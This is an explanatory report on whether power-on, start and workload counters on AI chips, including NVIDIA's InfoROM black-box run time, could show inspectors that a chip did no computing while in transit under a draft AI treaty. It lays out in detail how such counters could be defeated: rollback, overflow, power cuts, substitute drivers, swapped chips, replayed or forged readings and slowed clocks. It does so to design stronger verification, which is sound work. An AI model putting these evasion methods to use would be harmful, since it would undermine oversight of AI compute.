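# Power-on and workload counters as evidence that an AI chip was not used

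## What would show that an AI chip did no work between two readings?

A usage counter records how long a computer chip has run, how many times it has started, or how much work it has done, much as an odometer records how far a car has driven. The counter is inside the chip or on the board that carries it. Inspectors could use such counters for a kind of arms control on AI chips. An inspector would read the counter before a chip goes out of sight and again when the chip reappears. If the number has not changed, the inspector would conclude that nobody used the chip in between. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how the counter works and how the inspector reads it.

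AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors that do the arithmetic of AI very fast, both for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs a finished one. NVIDIA's H100 and Google's TPUs are examples. A single accelerator is of little use for training a leading model, so developers link hundreds or thousands of them and run them together for weeks or months, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes.

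### Why agreements count operations and gather chips

The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s measures speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the standard case for regulating by FLOP: large-scale computing is detectable because it takes buildings and a great deal of power, excludable because governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer, and quantifiable because FLOP give a number to write into a rule. The European Union's AI Act already attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identified computing power as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do. Treaty drafts have used the same measure since at least *An international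 treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and want to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans until somebody knows how to do it safely. Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Further training of models that existed before the agreement is capped at 10^23.

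Scher and colleagues would rather have limited a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they use operations as a proxy. The proxy becomes less reliable over time because, by an estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability about threefold each year. This is one reason their draft also restricts research.

A limit on operations is hard to check unless someone knows where the chips are. Scher and colleagues judge the security features of current chips too weak for inspectors to rely on from a distance, so their draft agreement would have chips gathered into declared facilities or destroyed. The rule applies to any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak rate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24,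 while a thousand would reach 10^24 in under twelve days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only this draft would gather chips in this way.

Article V supplies the timetable. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party must find its larger chip clusters, bring them into facilities declared to the treaty's technical body, and submit a register with locations, quantities and serial numbers. The biggest data centres can stay where they are and accept monitoring, so it is mostly the smaller collections that have to travel. Any later transfer needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Inspectors get the opportunity to observe it, and the body "may require" chain-of-custody records, meaning a log of who held the goods and when. Neither is automatic. (An appendix to the draft has a slower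 schedule, which gives the smallest clusters until the second year. It also has international inspectors accompany all *major* transfers, which leaves the minor ones.)

Article VII covers chips that have arrived. Under its third paragraph, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what some hardware is doing, the operator must power that hardware off, and inspectors or another approved mechanism must continually verify that it stays off.

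Neither article fully covers a chip on a truck. The chip should be off, but nobody is continually verifying anything unless someone travels with it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the fewer chips a violator needs, the easier it is to steal or divert them during transport. Remote location checks do not fill the gap. One method times a chip's replies to trusted servers to work out how far away it can be, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) concede in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that it offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing. A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it cannot reply.

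An earlier proposal, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), would confine data-centre chips to declared sites or "time-limited" transit between them. A time limit reduces the possible damage but doesn't rule it out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. For the second task, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting. A data centre's operator records what its chips did, lets others verify the record, and then argues that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain unexplained for a violation. A thousand chips in transit for ten days add 240,000 unexplained chip-hours. At the rates above, that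 is enough for most of a 10^24 FLOP training run, provided that somebody could set the chips up as a working cluster. Proof that the chips stayed off would account for all of those hours.

A usage counter would fit the draft by Scher and colleagues, though they do not propose one for this task. Article VII lists "on-chip hardware-enabled mechanisms" among the permitted methods of verification. In the appendix on locating chips, they mention that updates to firmware, the software that runs on the chip itself, could enable "usage verification", but they add that they would not rely on such firmware against a determined state.

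### One chip, two readings

Suppose an H100 has to move from site A to site B. At site A, an inspector reads its counters and watches the operator shut it down. Ten days later it arrives at site B, where the operator starts it for five minutes so a second inspector can read the counters again. The question is whether the chip computed anything during the ten-day interval.

Three kinds of counter could help answer this question. A power-on meter records the total time the chip has had power. A start counter goes up by one each time somebody switches the chip on or resets it. A workload counter adds up work done, such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data moved. NVIDIA's boards already keep a sort of run-time record, though not for inspectors. Suppose this chip has all three counters, and its workload counter goes up by one for every 10^15 FLOP, roughly a second's work for an H100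 at full speed. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Counter | At site A | At site B, if the chip stayed off | At site B, if it ran for two hours on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on meter (minutes) | 6,000 | 6,005 | 6,125 |
| Start counter | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Workload counter (10^15 FLOP) | 180,000 | 180,000 | up to about 187,000 |

Even an unused chip's counters increase slightly, because the inspector has to power on the chip to read them. "Unchanged" therefore has to mean unchanged after subtracting the declared start-ups, and "non-use" has to mean no computation beyond them. Someone must record each start-up and its length so that the inspector knows how much to subtract.

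The three counters also differ in what they miss. A reading of 14 on the start counter shows one start too many, but not whether the chip then ran for a minute or a week. If somebody kept the chip running on a battery from the moment it left site A, the start counter would show no extra start. The power-on meter would record that running time, but it doesn't distinguish an idle hour from a busy one. A workload counter measures something closer to what the treaty limits, but it has to cover every kind of work the chip can do.

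Shavit has already proposed a chip that keeps evidence for a later inspection. Its firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in the chip's memory, so that inspectors could work out months afterwards whether the chip had taken part in a forbidden training run. A snapshot contains far more information than a count, but it is also far more sensitive, since the model is usually the owner's most valuable secret. A counter reveals almost nothing about the owner's work. It cannot distinguish permitted computing from forbidden computing, but it doesn't need to if the chip should have been off the whole time.

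### Five conditions for trusting an unchanged count

An unchanged reading implies non-use if all of the following hold.

1. Every way of running the chip moves the counter. Suppose that the counter registers only 16-bit operations: it stands still while the chip trains a model in 8-bit numbers. Or suppose that the driver, the host computer's software that operates the chip, does the counting. Somebody can then run the chip under a different driver.

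2. Nobody can lower the count. Otherwise the chip runs for two hours, the power-on meter climbs to 6,120, and the owner writes 6,000 back before delivery. Running a counter past its maximum, so that it starts again from zero, is another way to lower it: a counter with 1,000 positions that stands at 412 will stand at 412 again after 1,000 more steps. Ansari judges the counters in today's chips the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because firmware interfaces give access to them and their designers had debugging in mind.

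3. The count survives loss of power. A counter in ordinary memory goes back to zero at every shutdown, so a chip that ran for nine of the ten days shows the same zero as a chip that never ran. This failure needs no tampering with the counter. Pulling the plug is enough.

4. The counter belongs to this chip and no other. If it does not, the operator can show the inspector an idle twin while the real chip works elsewhere. A counter on the board rather than in the chip leaves another opening, since somebody could run the chip on a second board and then move it back.

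5. The reading is authentic and current. If it is not, the operator's software can display 6,005 whatever the counter holds, or play back a genuine answer that it recorded the week before.

The fourth condition matters in practice. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the case, inspectors were shown non-working replica servers, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. A serial number on a sticker therefore doesn't prove which machine an inspector is looking at.

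The usual remedy for the fifth is attestation: the chip signs its reading with a secret key that is meant never to leave it, and the inspector checks the signature. But anyone who extracts the key can fake the reading. Scher and Thiergart make this point about chips that report their own location, and it applies equally to chips that report their own use. The reading at site A needs the same protection as the one at site B. If an operator can get 6,120 recorded at site A when the meter is at 6,000, the chip can run for two hours in transit and arrive with the number the second inspector expects.

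If the counter covers all use, never goes down and keeps its value without power, then any use of the chip raises the stored count. So if the stored count did not rise between two readings, the chip did not run between them. But the inspector sees only a number on a screen, so identity and authenticity are needed to show that this number is the stored count of the right chip at the right time. Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another, and an indelible counter is no use if the software displays a false value. An inspector who is 95% sure of each condition, with independent doubts, is only about 77% sure of all five (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77).

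How strictly to apply the condition that nobody can lower the count depends on who might try. Scher and Thiergart assume well-resourced states, and an absolute guarantee against those is probably out of reach. Ansari argues that treaty hardware should aim instead for tamper evidence, the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under that standard, nobody can lower the count without leaving a mark that an inspector would find. This weaker condition is more realistic, but it requires someone to look for the mark.

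### Why a raised count is easier to interpret

If the start counter reads 14 and the paperwork accounts for only 13 starts, that is strong evidence that somebody started the chip without recording it. The listed ways of cheating do little to weaken this evidence. Missed work, a rolled-back count and a memory wiped by power loss all make the number too low, and an operator who can fake a reading has no reason to fake an incriminating one. An electrical fault, a mix-up between two chips or sabotage by a third party could still raise the count, so a sensible inspector would ask questions before accusing anyone. The excess is also only a minimum, since the chip may have done more than the counter recorded. The counter would record a start by a customs officer and one by a smuggler in the same way, so it does not show why the chip was started.

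Both an honest operator and a successful cheat would present an unchanged count. The count is evidence only about use, so a chip that spent the ten days in the wrong warehouse, or being taken apart and reassembled in a laboratory, can give the same reading. How much an unchanged count should reassure anyone depends on how often a cheat would succeed. A chip that stayed off shows an unchanged count practically every time. If a violator could break at least one of the five conditions half the time, an unchanged reading only doubles the odds that the chip stayed off. If the violator would succeed one time in a hundred, it multiplies those odds by a hundred. If the owner can reset the counter at will, the factor is close to one, and the inspector learns almost nothing from the reading.

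## What do today's chips already record about their own use?

NVIDIA's boards already count the total seconds that a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of accelerator NVIDIA makes) has had its driver loaded, and they keep this total when the power goes off. Since version 595 of NVIDIA's management library, a program on the host computer can read it. The boards also record memory faults, energy and running programs, and the server that holds them has its own hour meters. Data-centre staff use these records to find faults and allocate machines. Very few of the records were designed to convince a suspicious outsider, and most of the counts reset to zero whenever the driver reloads.

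NVIDIA's management library, NVML, gives other programs access to the records. The command-line tool nvidia-smi uses NVML to print the same values for a person to read. Both run on the host computer, so the chip's owner controls them.

### The black box on an NVIDIA board

The run-time total is in the InfoROM, which NVIDIA's nvidia-smi manual describes as "a small, persistent store of configuration and state data for the GPU". Boards have had non-volatile memory for this purpose since the Fermi generation of 2010, according to NVIDIA's programming reference page *cuda.core.system.InforomInfo*. One object in the store is called BBX, for black box.

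The function nvmlDeviceGetBBXTimeData_v1 reads the total. NVIDIA's *Device Queries* defines its result as the cumulative number of seconds the GPU has had the driver loaded. It lists the function as available for all products with an InfoROM, though a device without the feature can still return a "not supported" error. NVIDIA's *Change Log* shows that the function was added between versions 590 and 595. The black box is older, since a function that reports when it was last saved was added around version 535. An inspector would need only the difference between two readings, so it would not matter when a particular board began counting.

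NVIDIA's *nvmlBBXTimeData_v1_t Struct Reference* (2026) shows that the query returns a single whole number. On ordinary computers a number of this type has 32 bits, so it could count seconds for about 136 years before starting again from zero. Cheating by running the returned value past its maximum is therefore impractical. But a single number leaves no room for a date, a count of start-ups or a signature.

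For the H100 that travels from site A to site B, the black box would read 360,000 seconds after 6,000 minutes with the driver loaded. At site B it would read 360,300 if the chip had stayed off on the way and 367,500 if it had run for two hours. A resolution of one second is easily enough to distinguish the two cases.

The nvidia-smi manual describes the figure as the time *stored* in the black box, so it may lag behind the session in progress, which complicates taking the difference between two readings. If the inspector at site A reads a stored value and the driver saves a newer one at shutdown, the total will have risen by the time the chip reaches site B, even if nobody did anything wrong. The inspectors would have to log each reading and when the driver was loaded and unloaded.

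### What "driver loaded" measures

In normal use, a program that computes on the GPU needs the driver, and the driver needs a powered GPU. But a chip can also be powered without a driver, or have a driver and no work to do. The run-time total is therefore an upper limit on computing time under NVIDIA's ordinary software, and a lower limit on powered time.

The driver can be loaded for much longer than the chip spends computing. On Linux, NVIDIA's driver has a setting called persistence mode that keeps it loaded when no program is using the GPU, so that the next program starts faster. A server in this mode could add 86,400 seconds a day to the total while doing nothing. The total would therefore be a very poor measure of how much a chip in a working data centre had computed. If the chip should have been in a crate, the difference hardly matters, because the driver should not have been loaded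 at all.

NVIDIA's documents also use "loaded" in two senses. *Data Persistence* says that the driver initialises a GPU when a program tries to use it and normally shuts the GPU down after the last program exits, while the kernel driver (the part that runs inside the operating system) stays loaded throughout. But the manual for nvidia-smi says that the Linux driver unloads when no program is active. An idle server adds time all day if the black box uses the first sense, but adds none until somebody starts a program if it uses the second. An engineer could find out which in an afternoon by turning persistence mode off, leaving a GPU idle for an hour and comparing the readings before and after. This should be done before anyone writes an allowance for start-ups into an inspection procedure.

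A rise of 7,200 seconds in the counter means the driver was loaded on that board for about two hours. The board might have been training a model, or a technician might have been testing it. The inspector can still calculate the most computation the board could have done. Two hours at full speed is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the draft treaty's threshold for approval.

An unchanged total is harder to use. The chip could have had power for the whole ten days without anyone loading the driver, which would usually be harmless. It could also have been computing under other software that does not keep the record. Whether that is possible depends on which component writes the total, and the entry in *Device Queries* does not specify this. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a small management processor that runs NVIDIA's firmware and takes over part of the driver's work. If that firmware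 keeps the black box, replacing the software on the host might not stop the count, but if the driver on the host keeps it, the count includes only what the owner's software records.

### How the total reaches storage

Flash memory wears out if a device rewrites it constantly, so devices usually keep a running figure in ordinary memory and save it to flash from time to time. NVIDIA calls each save a flush, and its published driver code shows part of how this works. A version with a copyright date of 2023 includes a command that returns the start time of the last flush and how many microseconds it took. If the black box has not yet been flushed, the command returns "not ready", so a driver can run for at least a while before its first save.

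That code shows how to query a flush, but not what fields the stored record contains or how often flushes happen. An abrupt power cut presumably loses whatever has built up since the last save. If the driver saves every *f* seconds and the chip loses power *n* times without a proper shutdown, the total can fall short by up to *n* × *f* seconds. Ten power cuts could therefore hide up to ten minutes if the driver saves every minute, or up to ten hours if it saves every hour. A start counter would help an inspector by putting an upper limit on *n*, but nvidia-smi prints no count of starts beside the run time.

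Anyone with a board could measure *f*. The library reports the time of the latest flush, so polling it repeatedly would show when each flush happens. Cutting the power at a known time and then reading the total would show how much is actually lost. Neither test needs NVIDIA's cooperation, although a later driver could change the results.

NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_last_bbx_flush_time* covers only black box flushes "during the current run", so an inspector at site B cannot use it to find when the black box was last saved before they switched the chip on. That earlier time would be good evidence, because a date in the middle of the journey would need explaining.

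More of the design is visible for the black box in another NVIDIA product, a switch chip that connects GPUs to one another. NVIDIA's *inforom lr10*, a file from the switch's driver code, lists routines to load the black box, unload it, add an error event and fetch data. The loading routine takes the time in nanoseconds and the type and version of the operating system. The driver therefore supplies the switch's black box with the time, and the dates in the record can be no more accurate than the clock they came from. The GPU's black box may work differently. If it works the same way, an inspector should put more weight on its total of seconds than on any date stored with it, and should still ask what clock measures the seconds.

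### How far an inspector could trust the run time

The black box's main strength is that its record survives a loss of power, which is what the InfoROM is for, though any time since the last flush is lost. Its coverage is weaker because, as explained above, the total depends on the driver, which an unfriendly owner can choose.

nvidia-smi has no option that resets the run time. That gives some protection against a careless administrator, but it is far from proof that the number can only go up. The InfoROM is rewritable flash memory, and *Data Persistence* warns that users can explicitly clear some of the state stored there. NVIDIA's software checks the InfoROM's contents with checksums, which are short numbers computed from the data. A checksum reveals accidental corruption because damaged data no longer match it, but computing one requires no secret, so a match does not prove who wrote the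 data. Before an inspector could treat the run time as a secure meter, NVIDIA would need to state what stops a board's owner from writing to that part of the flash.

The store is also on the board, not in the processor mounted on it. A GPU's serial number is the one printed on its board, and several GPUs on one board may share it. Each GPU also has its own identifier, the UUID, which NVIDIA calls globally unique and immutable and which does not appear on any label. An inspector who recorded only the serial number would identify the board but not necessarily the chip. Recording both is easy and would expose a clumsy swap of the chip, at least if the readings haven't been falsified.

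The reading may not be trustworthy, since it passes through the owner's computer and carries no signature. NVIDIA's library can request a signed attestation report from a GPU in confidential computing, a mode that protects data from the machine's operator. For its switch systems, NVIDIA lists signed measurements of firmware images, including those for the server's management controller, the processor's start-up code and the switch chip. Each signing key has a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA. These signatures identify the code on a device but don't show that the hours in its log are correct.

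A signature on firmware could still help indirectly. If genuine firmware on the GPU recorded the run time and blocked any reduction, proof that the firmware was genuine would make the recorded time somewhat more credible. The proof would also have to cover the firmware that ran in transit, but an inspector at site B can see only what is running there.

The black box provides decent evidence of use by people who don't know that it exists. A warehouse worker who plugs in a borrowed server for a weekend, using the ordinary driver, will probably add many thousands of seconds to the recorded total. If the suspect is a state that has planned the diversion and employs its own driver programmers, an unchanged total should count as very weak evidence that the chip was not used until someone has established who writes the record and what protects it.

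### Memory errors and repairs

The InfoROM's other lifetime counts concern faults. Data-centre GPUs protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds spare bits to the data so that the hardware can detect a flipped bit and often repair it. NVIDIA's volatile counts of these errors cover the period since the driver last loaded, while its aggregate counts "persist indefinitely and thus act as a lifetime counter", according to the nvidia-smi manual.

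Volatile counts don't last long enough to show whether a chip was used during a journey. On a Linux machine without persistence mode or another program that keeps the driver in use, they reset every time someone runs a computing program.

Aggregate error counts persist, although an administrator can reset them with nvidia-smi on GPUs older than the Ampere generation of 2020. The tool can't reset them on Ampere or later chips, including the H100. The error count on a modern board therefore has a clearer documented restriction on resets than the run time does. However, the restriction applies to NVIDIA's tool and does not guarantee that the counts can't be changed in the underlying flash memory.

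A healthy chip makes few errors, so an unchanged error count is weak evidence that it stayed off. Suppose a GPU logs one error in an average month of running. The chance of an error during two hours of secret use is about 0.3%, so an unchanged count is almost no evidence about those two hours. Even ten days of continuous running would leave the count unchanged about 72% of the time, so an unchanged count would multiply the odds that the chip stayed off, rather than ran throughout, by only about 1.4 (1/0.72). A raised count is more informative, because an error can enter the record only if the chip was running when the error happened or when a later check found it.

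Memory repairs leave a similar record. When part of a GPU's memory becomes unreliable, the driver can retire the affected page so that no program uses it again. NVIDIA stores the list of retired pages in the InfoROM, and the library can return each page's address and a timestamp. GPUs from Ampere onwards can also remap a faulty row of memory to a spare one. Each memory bank has a fixed number of spare rows, and each remapping uses one up.

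Retired pages and remapped rows are even rarer than errors, so they cannot measure how much a chip was used. But a page retired mid-journey would strongly suggest that the chip was running then, if the clock behind the timestamp was right. These records may also help identify a chip, since two GPUs are unlikely to have exactly the same bad pages.

Some NVIDIA GPUs also have a gauge that measures wear directly. Their power smoothing feature evens out swings in electricity demand in large data centres, and the circuitry that does this wears down with use. nvidia-smi shows the percentage of the circuitry's lifetime that remains. Physical wear is an attractive basis for a counter because it is hard to undo. But this gauge moves only when power smoothing is on, and users with the right permissions can turn the feature off. The gauge is also very coarse. If the circuitry were good for five years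 of use, one percentage point would be 18 days, longer than the whole journey in the example.

### Energy, programs and utilisation

NVIDIA's most detailed measurements come much closer to recording work, but none of them lasts. The best example is the total energy a GPU has consumed since the driver was last reloaded, which the library reports in millijoules. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so two hours at full load would add about five billion millijoules. An idle chip draws far less, so this total could distinguish an idle hour from a busy one, which the run time cannot do. But the driver has to load again at site B before anyone can read the total, and loading it restarts the count. A chip that trained a model throughout the trip from site A would therefore show the same small total as one that stayed in its box.

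Process accounting has the same weakness and several others. When it is on, the driver keeps statistics on each computing program that runs on the GPU, and these remain available after the program ends. *Change Log* shows that version 610 of the library added the number of utilisation samples for each program and the sums of those samples for the processor and its memory. One could use these to estimate how long a program kept the chip busy. This is very useful for a data centre that wants to know which team used which machine.

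An administrator has to switch accounting on, though, and the setting lapses when the driver shuts the GPU down. The list of programs has a fixed length, so new entries eventually overwrite the oldest. An administrator can also clear the list, and it is lost when the kernel driver unloads. In most environments, according to *Data Persistence*, that means when the machine shuts down.

Utilisation, the figure that most operators watch, covers the shortest period of all. It is the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one program was running on the GPU. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second, depending on the product. One small program running without a pause is enough for 100%, so utilisation doesn't measure how hard the chip worked.

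nvidia-smi may also show high utilisation when nobody has run anything, because the driver checks through the memory when it starts up with error correction enabled. An inspector who looked during start-up could mistake this for a workload.

Recent versions of NVML have added more telemetry, including performance samples, a history of traffic on the links between GPUs, and error records in a standard industry format called CPER. NVIDIA's tool displays the CPER records and a general event log only from the latest driver load onwards. This suits commercial operators, who collect such figures every few seconds and store them on other machines, so they don't need the GPU to keep them. Those external logs may be all an inspector needs if a chip stays in one data centre under continuous observation, but no external machine collects data from a chip on a truck.

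### Chips from other makers

An agreement on AI chips would have to cover more than NVIDIA's. AMD's accelerators come with a management library much like NVML. AMD's *Data Structures* lists the formats programs can use to exchange data with it, including formats for a chip's identity, its board, its clocks, a counter value, and CPER error records with a header and a timestamp. Having a format for a counter value does not imply that the board keeps a lifetime total when the power is off.

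BBX is NVIDIA's own record, so what is known about it does not apply to AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs, Intel's Gaudi or Huawei's Ascend. As with BBX, each maker would have to explain what makes the total rise, which component writes it, how often it is saved to storage, and who can change it. Google also differs from NVIDIA in that it runs most TPUs in its own data centres, where it would be both the designer of the counter and the operator under inspection.

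### The server around the chip

Accelerators often ship inside complete servers, typically eight to a machine, and other parts of the server also record operating time. The most familiar example is the solid-state drive, which routinely keeps a lifetime total of powered hours and a count of power cycles. Many drives also count unsafe shutdowns, in which the power failed before the computer had told the drive to prepare. A GPU's black box could lose its latest seconds in the same kind of event, so an inspector can use the drive's count to judge when to suspect a gap in the GPU's record.

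A drive usually counts its power-on time in whole hours, so a half-hour session may not change the count, though it should still add a power cycle. More importantly, the drive records its own use, not the GPUs'. A technician can remove a drive in seconds and run the server without it, or install the GPUs in a different machine. Drive hours are therefore informative only if the inspector has some other reason to believe that the drive and the GPUs stayed in the same server.

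The server's management controller is a small separate computer on the main board. It lets staff switch the server on or off remotely, and it works even when the main processor is off, as long as the machine is plugged in. It normally keeps a log of events such as power-ups and faults. The log entries are dated, unlike most of the GPU's counters, so they could show when somebody started the machine. But administrators can usually clear the log, and it may discard its oldest entries when full.

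The controller also has its own connection to the GPU, which does not run through the server's main operating system. A change to OpenBMC (2025), an open-source software project for management controllers, lets the controller read an NVIDIA GPU's driver version and publish it over a standard management interface. An NVIDIA engineer contributed the change in December 2025. A driver version is not evidence of past use, but if NVIDIA made the run time available this way too, an inspector could compare the readings from the controller and the operating system, and a cheat would have to falsify both. That would make cheating harder but still possible, because the owner normally administers the controller as well.

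Network hardware supplies another clock. NVIDIA's *mlxuptime Utility* describes a tool that prints how long a device has been up, and its sample output shows fractions of a second to six decimal places. Up time ordinarily runs from the latest start, so it can't show whether the device was used before its last shutdown. It could only reveal that a device had been left running. For example, if an operator claims to have plugged in a server five minutes ago but its network card has been up for ten hours, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy. Many servers also contain a security chip, which can keep a clock and a count of restarts with better protection than an ordinary log.

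The table compares the records by the properties that matter when a chip goes unobserved for a period. "Signed" describes the reading itself, not the firmware that produces it.

| Record | Smallest step | Survives power-off? | Who can reset it? | Signed? | Main weakness as evidence of non-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA black-box run time | 1 second | Yes, up to the last flush | No option in nvidia-smi; protection of the flash unclear | No | Follows the driver, not the chip's power or work |
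| Volatile memory-error counts | 1 error | No | An administrator, or any driver reload | No | Cover only the latest session |
| Aggregate memory-error counts | 1 error | Yes | An administrator before Ampere; no option in nvidia-smi since | No | Most short periods of use cause no error |
| Retired pages and remapped rows | 1 page or row | Yes | No option in nvidia-smi | No | Even rarer than errors |
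| Power-smoothing wear | 1 percentage point | Wear is physical; storage of the gauge unclear | No option listed with the gauge | No | Stands still when the feature is off |
| GPU energy total | 1 millijoule | No | Anyone who can reload the driver | No | Back to zero before the second reading |
| Process accounting | 1 program | No | An administrator, or any driver unload | No | Optional, and of limited length |
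| GPU utilisation | 1/6 to 1 second per sample | No | Nothing to reset | No | Describes only the present moment |
| Network device up time | 1 microsecond | No | Anyone who can restart the device | No | Covers only the time since the latest start |
| Drive hours and power cycles | Usually 1 hour; 1 cycle | Yes | Usually no ordinary user command | Not normally | Belong to a part that is easy to remove |
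| Management-controller log | 1 event | Usually | Usually an administrator | Not normally | Covers the server, not the GPU |

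## Should a counter measure powered time, clock cycles or arithmetic?

NVIDIA's black box counts the seconds that a GPU has had its driver loaded, which differs from both the time it had power and the work it did. A counter built for inspectors could measure something more suitable. If inspectors only need to know whether a chip ran at all, the best choice is probably powered time or clock cycles, together with a count of starts. Arithmetic matters more to a treaty, but a count of it is hard to define and can easily miss some kinds of work.

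### Time, starts and clock cycles

A powered-time counter needs an oscillator (a circuit that ticks at a steady rate) and logic that counts the ticks whenever the chip has power. A chip can compute only while it is powered, so the count includes all computing time as long as nobody can power the arithmetic units without also powering the counter. Large chips have several power supplies, so designers would have to prevent that, for example by wiring the arithmetic units so that they cannot start until the counter is running.

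The oscillator is the weak point. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say that researchers need to find out how to protect a chip's clock from someone who slows it by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. If the clock ran at half speed, a ten-hour session would add only five hours to the count. The count would badly understate use, but it would still be well above zero.

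Starts are even easier to sense, because a chip already produces a reset signal when it powers up. Deciding what counts as a start is harder, since a GPU can also reset without losing power. For example, an H100 has to reset before it can enter or leave its confidential-computing mode (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). If the counter includes these resets, an honest technician who switches the mode will add a start that someone has to explain.

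A clock cycle is one pulse of the signal that keeps a processor's circuits in step. The arithmetic units can do at most a fixed amount of work per cycle, so anyone who slows this clock to keep the count down also slows the computation. A separate oscillator lacks this advantage because it could be slowed without slowing the computation. Inspectors can also use the cycle count to calculate the most work the chip could have done. An H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, or about 550,000 operations per cycle.

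Chips save power by slowing or stopping the clock in idle parts, so the count depends on where the designers attach the counter. The *Nsight Compute Release Notes*, for NVIDIA's tool that measures how programs perform on a GPU, distinguish figures per elapsed cycle from figures per active cycle. A count of elapsed cycles behaves much like powered time, while a count of active cycles is more like a measure of work. A GPU also has separate clocks for its memory and some other parts, and a counter on one clock misses activity on the others. To show non-use, the counter should record the elapsed cycles of the clock that drives the arithmetic units.

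### Arithmetic, energy and data traffic

Most AI arithmetic takes place in a GPU's tensor units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A counter could go up with every tensor instruction, or with every cycle in which these units are busy. But it would miss work done on the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, which a program can use instead. On an H100, these do about 6.7 × 10^13 32-bit operations a second, roughly a fifteenth of the tensor units' 16-bit speed. Training a model this way is very inefficient, but a thousand H100s doing so at half speed for ten days would still do about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, three times the level at which the draft treaty requires approval.

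A FLOP counter has to cover both sets of units. For each instruction, it adds the number of operations the instruction performs, so its designers need a correct operation count for every instruction and number format on the chip.

An energy counter uses a sensor to measure the voltage and current going into the chip, and a circuit to add up their product over time. All computing takes energy, whatever the number format. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider power readings difficult to falsify without physical changes to the hardware, and suggest using them to check other measurements. But idle chips use energy too. If a GPU draws 100 watts when idle and 600 watts when computing, twelve idle hours add as much to the count as two hours of computing.

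A counter could also measure data traffic. Circuits that control the memory can count each block of data that moves between the processor and its memory chips, but this misses work on data small enough to stay inside the processor. A counter on the chip's external links would record data passing to and from the host computer and other accelerators. Large training runs move enormous amounts of data over these links, while a single chip running a finished chatbot might take in a question and send out an answer of only a few kilobytes. The count would still rise, because a useful computation has to receive input and deliver a result. However, a chip exchanges some data with its host whenever it starts, and a small job could go unnoticed in that traffic.

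The quantities also differ in how much they reveal about the owner's work, and in whether harmless activity moves them.

| Quantity | What its total reveals about the owner's work | Does idling move it? | Does a self-test move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered time | Hours switched on | Yes | Yes |
| Starts | How often somebody restarted the chip | No | Yes, once per reset |
| Elapsed clock cycles | Roughly, hours switched on and average clock speed | Yes, usually at a lower rate | Yes |
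| Tensor-unit activity | Time spent on AI-style arithmetic | No | Only if the test uses those units |
| FLOP | Amount of arithmetic; for a whole cluster, the possible size of a training run | No | Yes, if the test does floating-point arithmetic |
| Energy | How hard the chip worked on average | Yes | Yes |
| Memory traffic | How much data the work needed | Very little | Yes, especially a memory test |
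| Interconnect traffic | Whether the chip worked alone or in a cluster | Very little | Usually a little |

### A ten-minute self-test, as each counter would show it

Suppose an H100 travels from site A to site B, where a technician tests it for ten minutes before an inspector reads its counters. The chip spends two minutes starting up and idling, four minutes writing to and reading from its memory at 3,000 gigabytes (GB) a second, and four minutes multiplying matrices at half its peak speed. The table shows how much each counter rises from its reading at site A. The last two columns add a secret two-hour session during the trip, in which the chip either idled or computed at half its peak speed.

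The numbers are invented but realistic. They are based on a chip that runs at 1.8 billion cycles a second when busy and 0.3 billion when idle. The chip draws 100 watts when idle, 400 in the memory test and 600 when computing. The secret computation moves 1,500 GB a second to and from memory.

| Counter | Self-test only | Plus two idle hours | Plus two hours of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered time | 10 minutes | 130 minutes | 130 minutes |
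| Starts | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Elapsed clock cycles | 0.9 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 13.9 trillion |
| Tensor-unit busy time | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 62 minutes |
| FLOP | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 3.7 × 10^18 |
| Energy | 0.07 kWh | 0.27 kWh | 1.27 kWh |
| Memory traffic | 720 terabytes | about 720 terabytes | about 11,500 terabytes |
| Interconnect traffic | a few GB | a few GB | from a few GB to over 6,000 terabytes |

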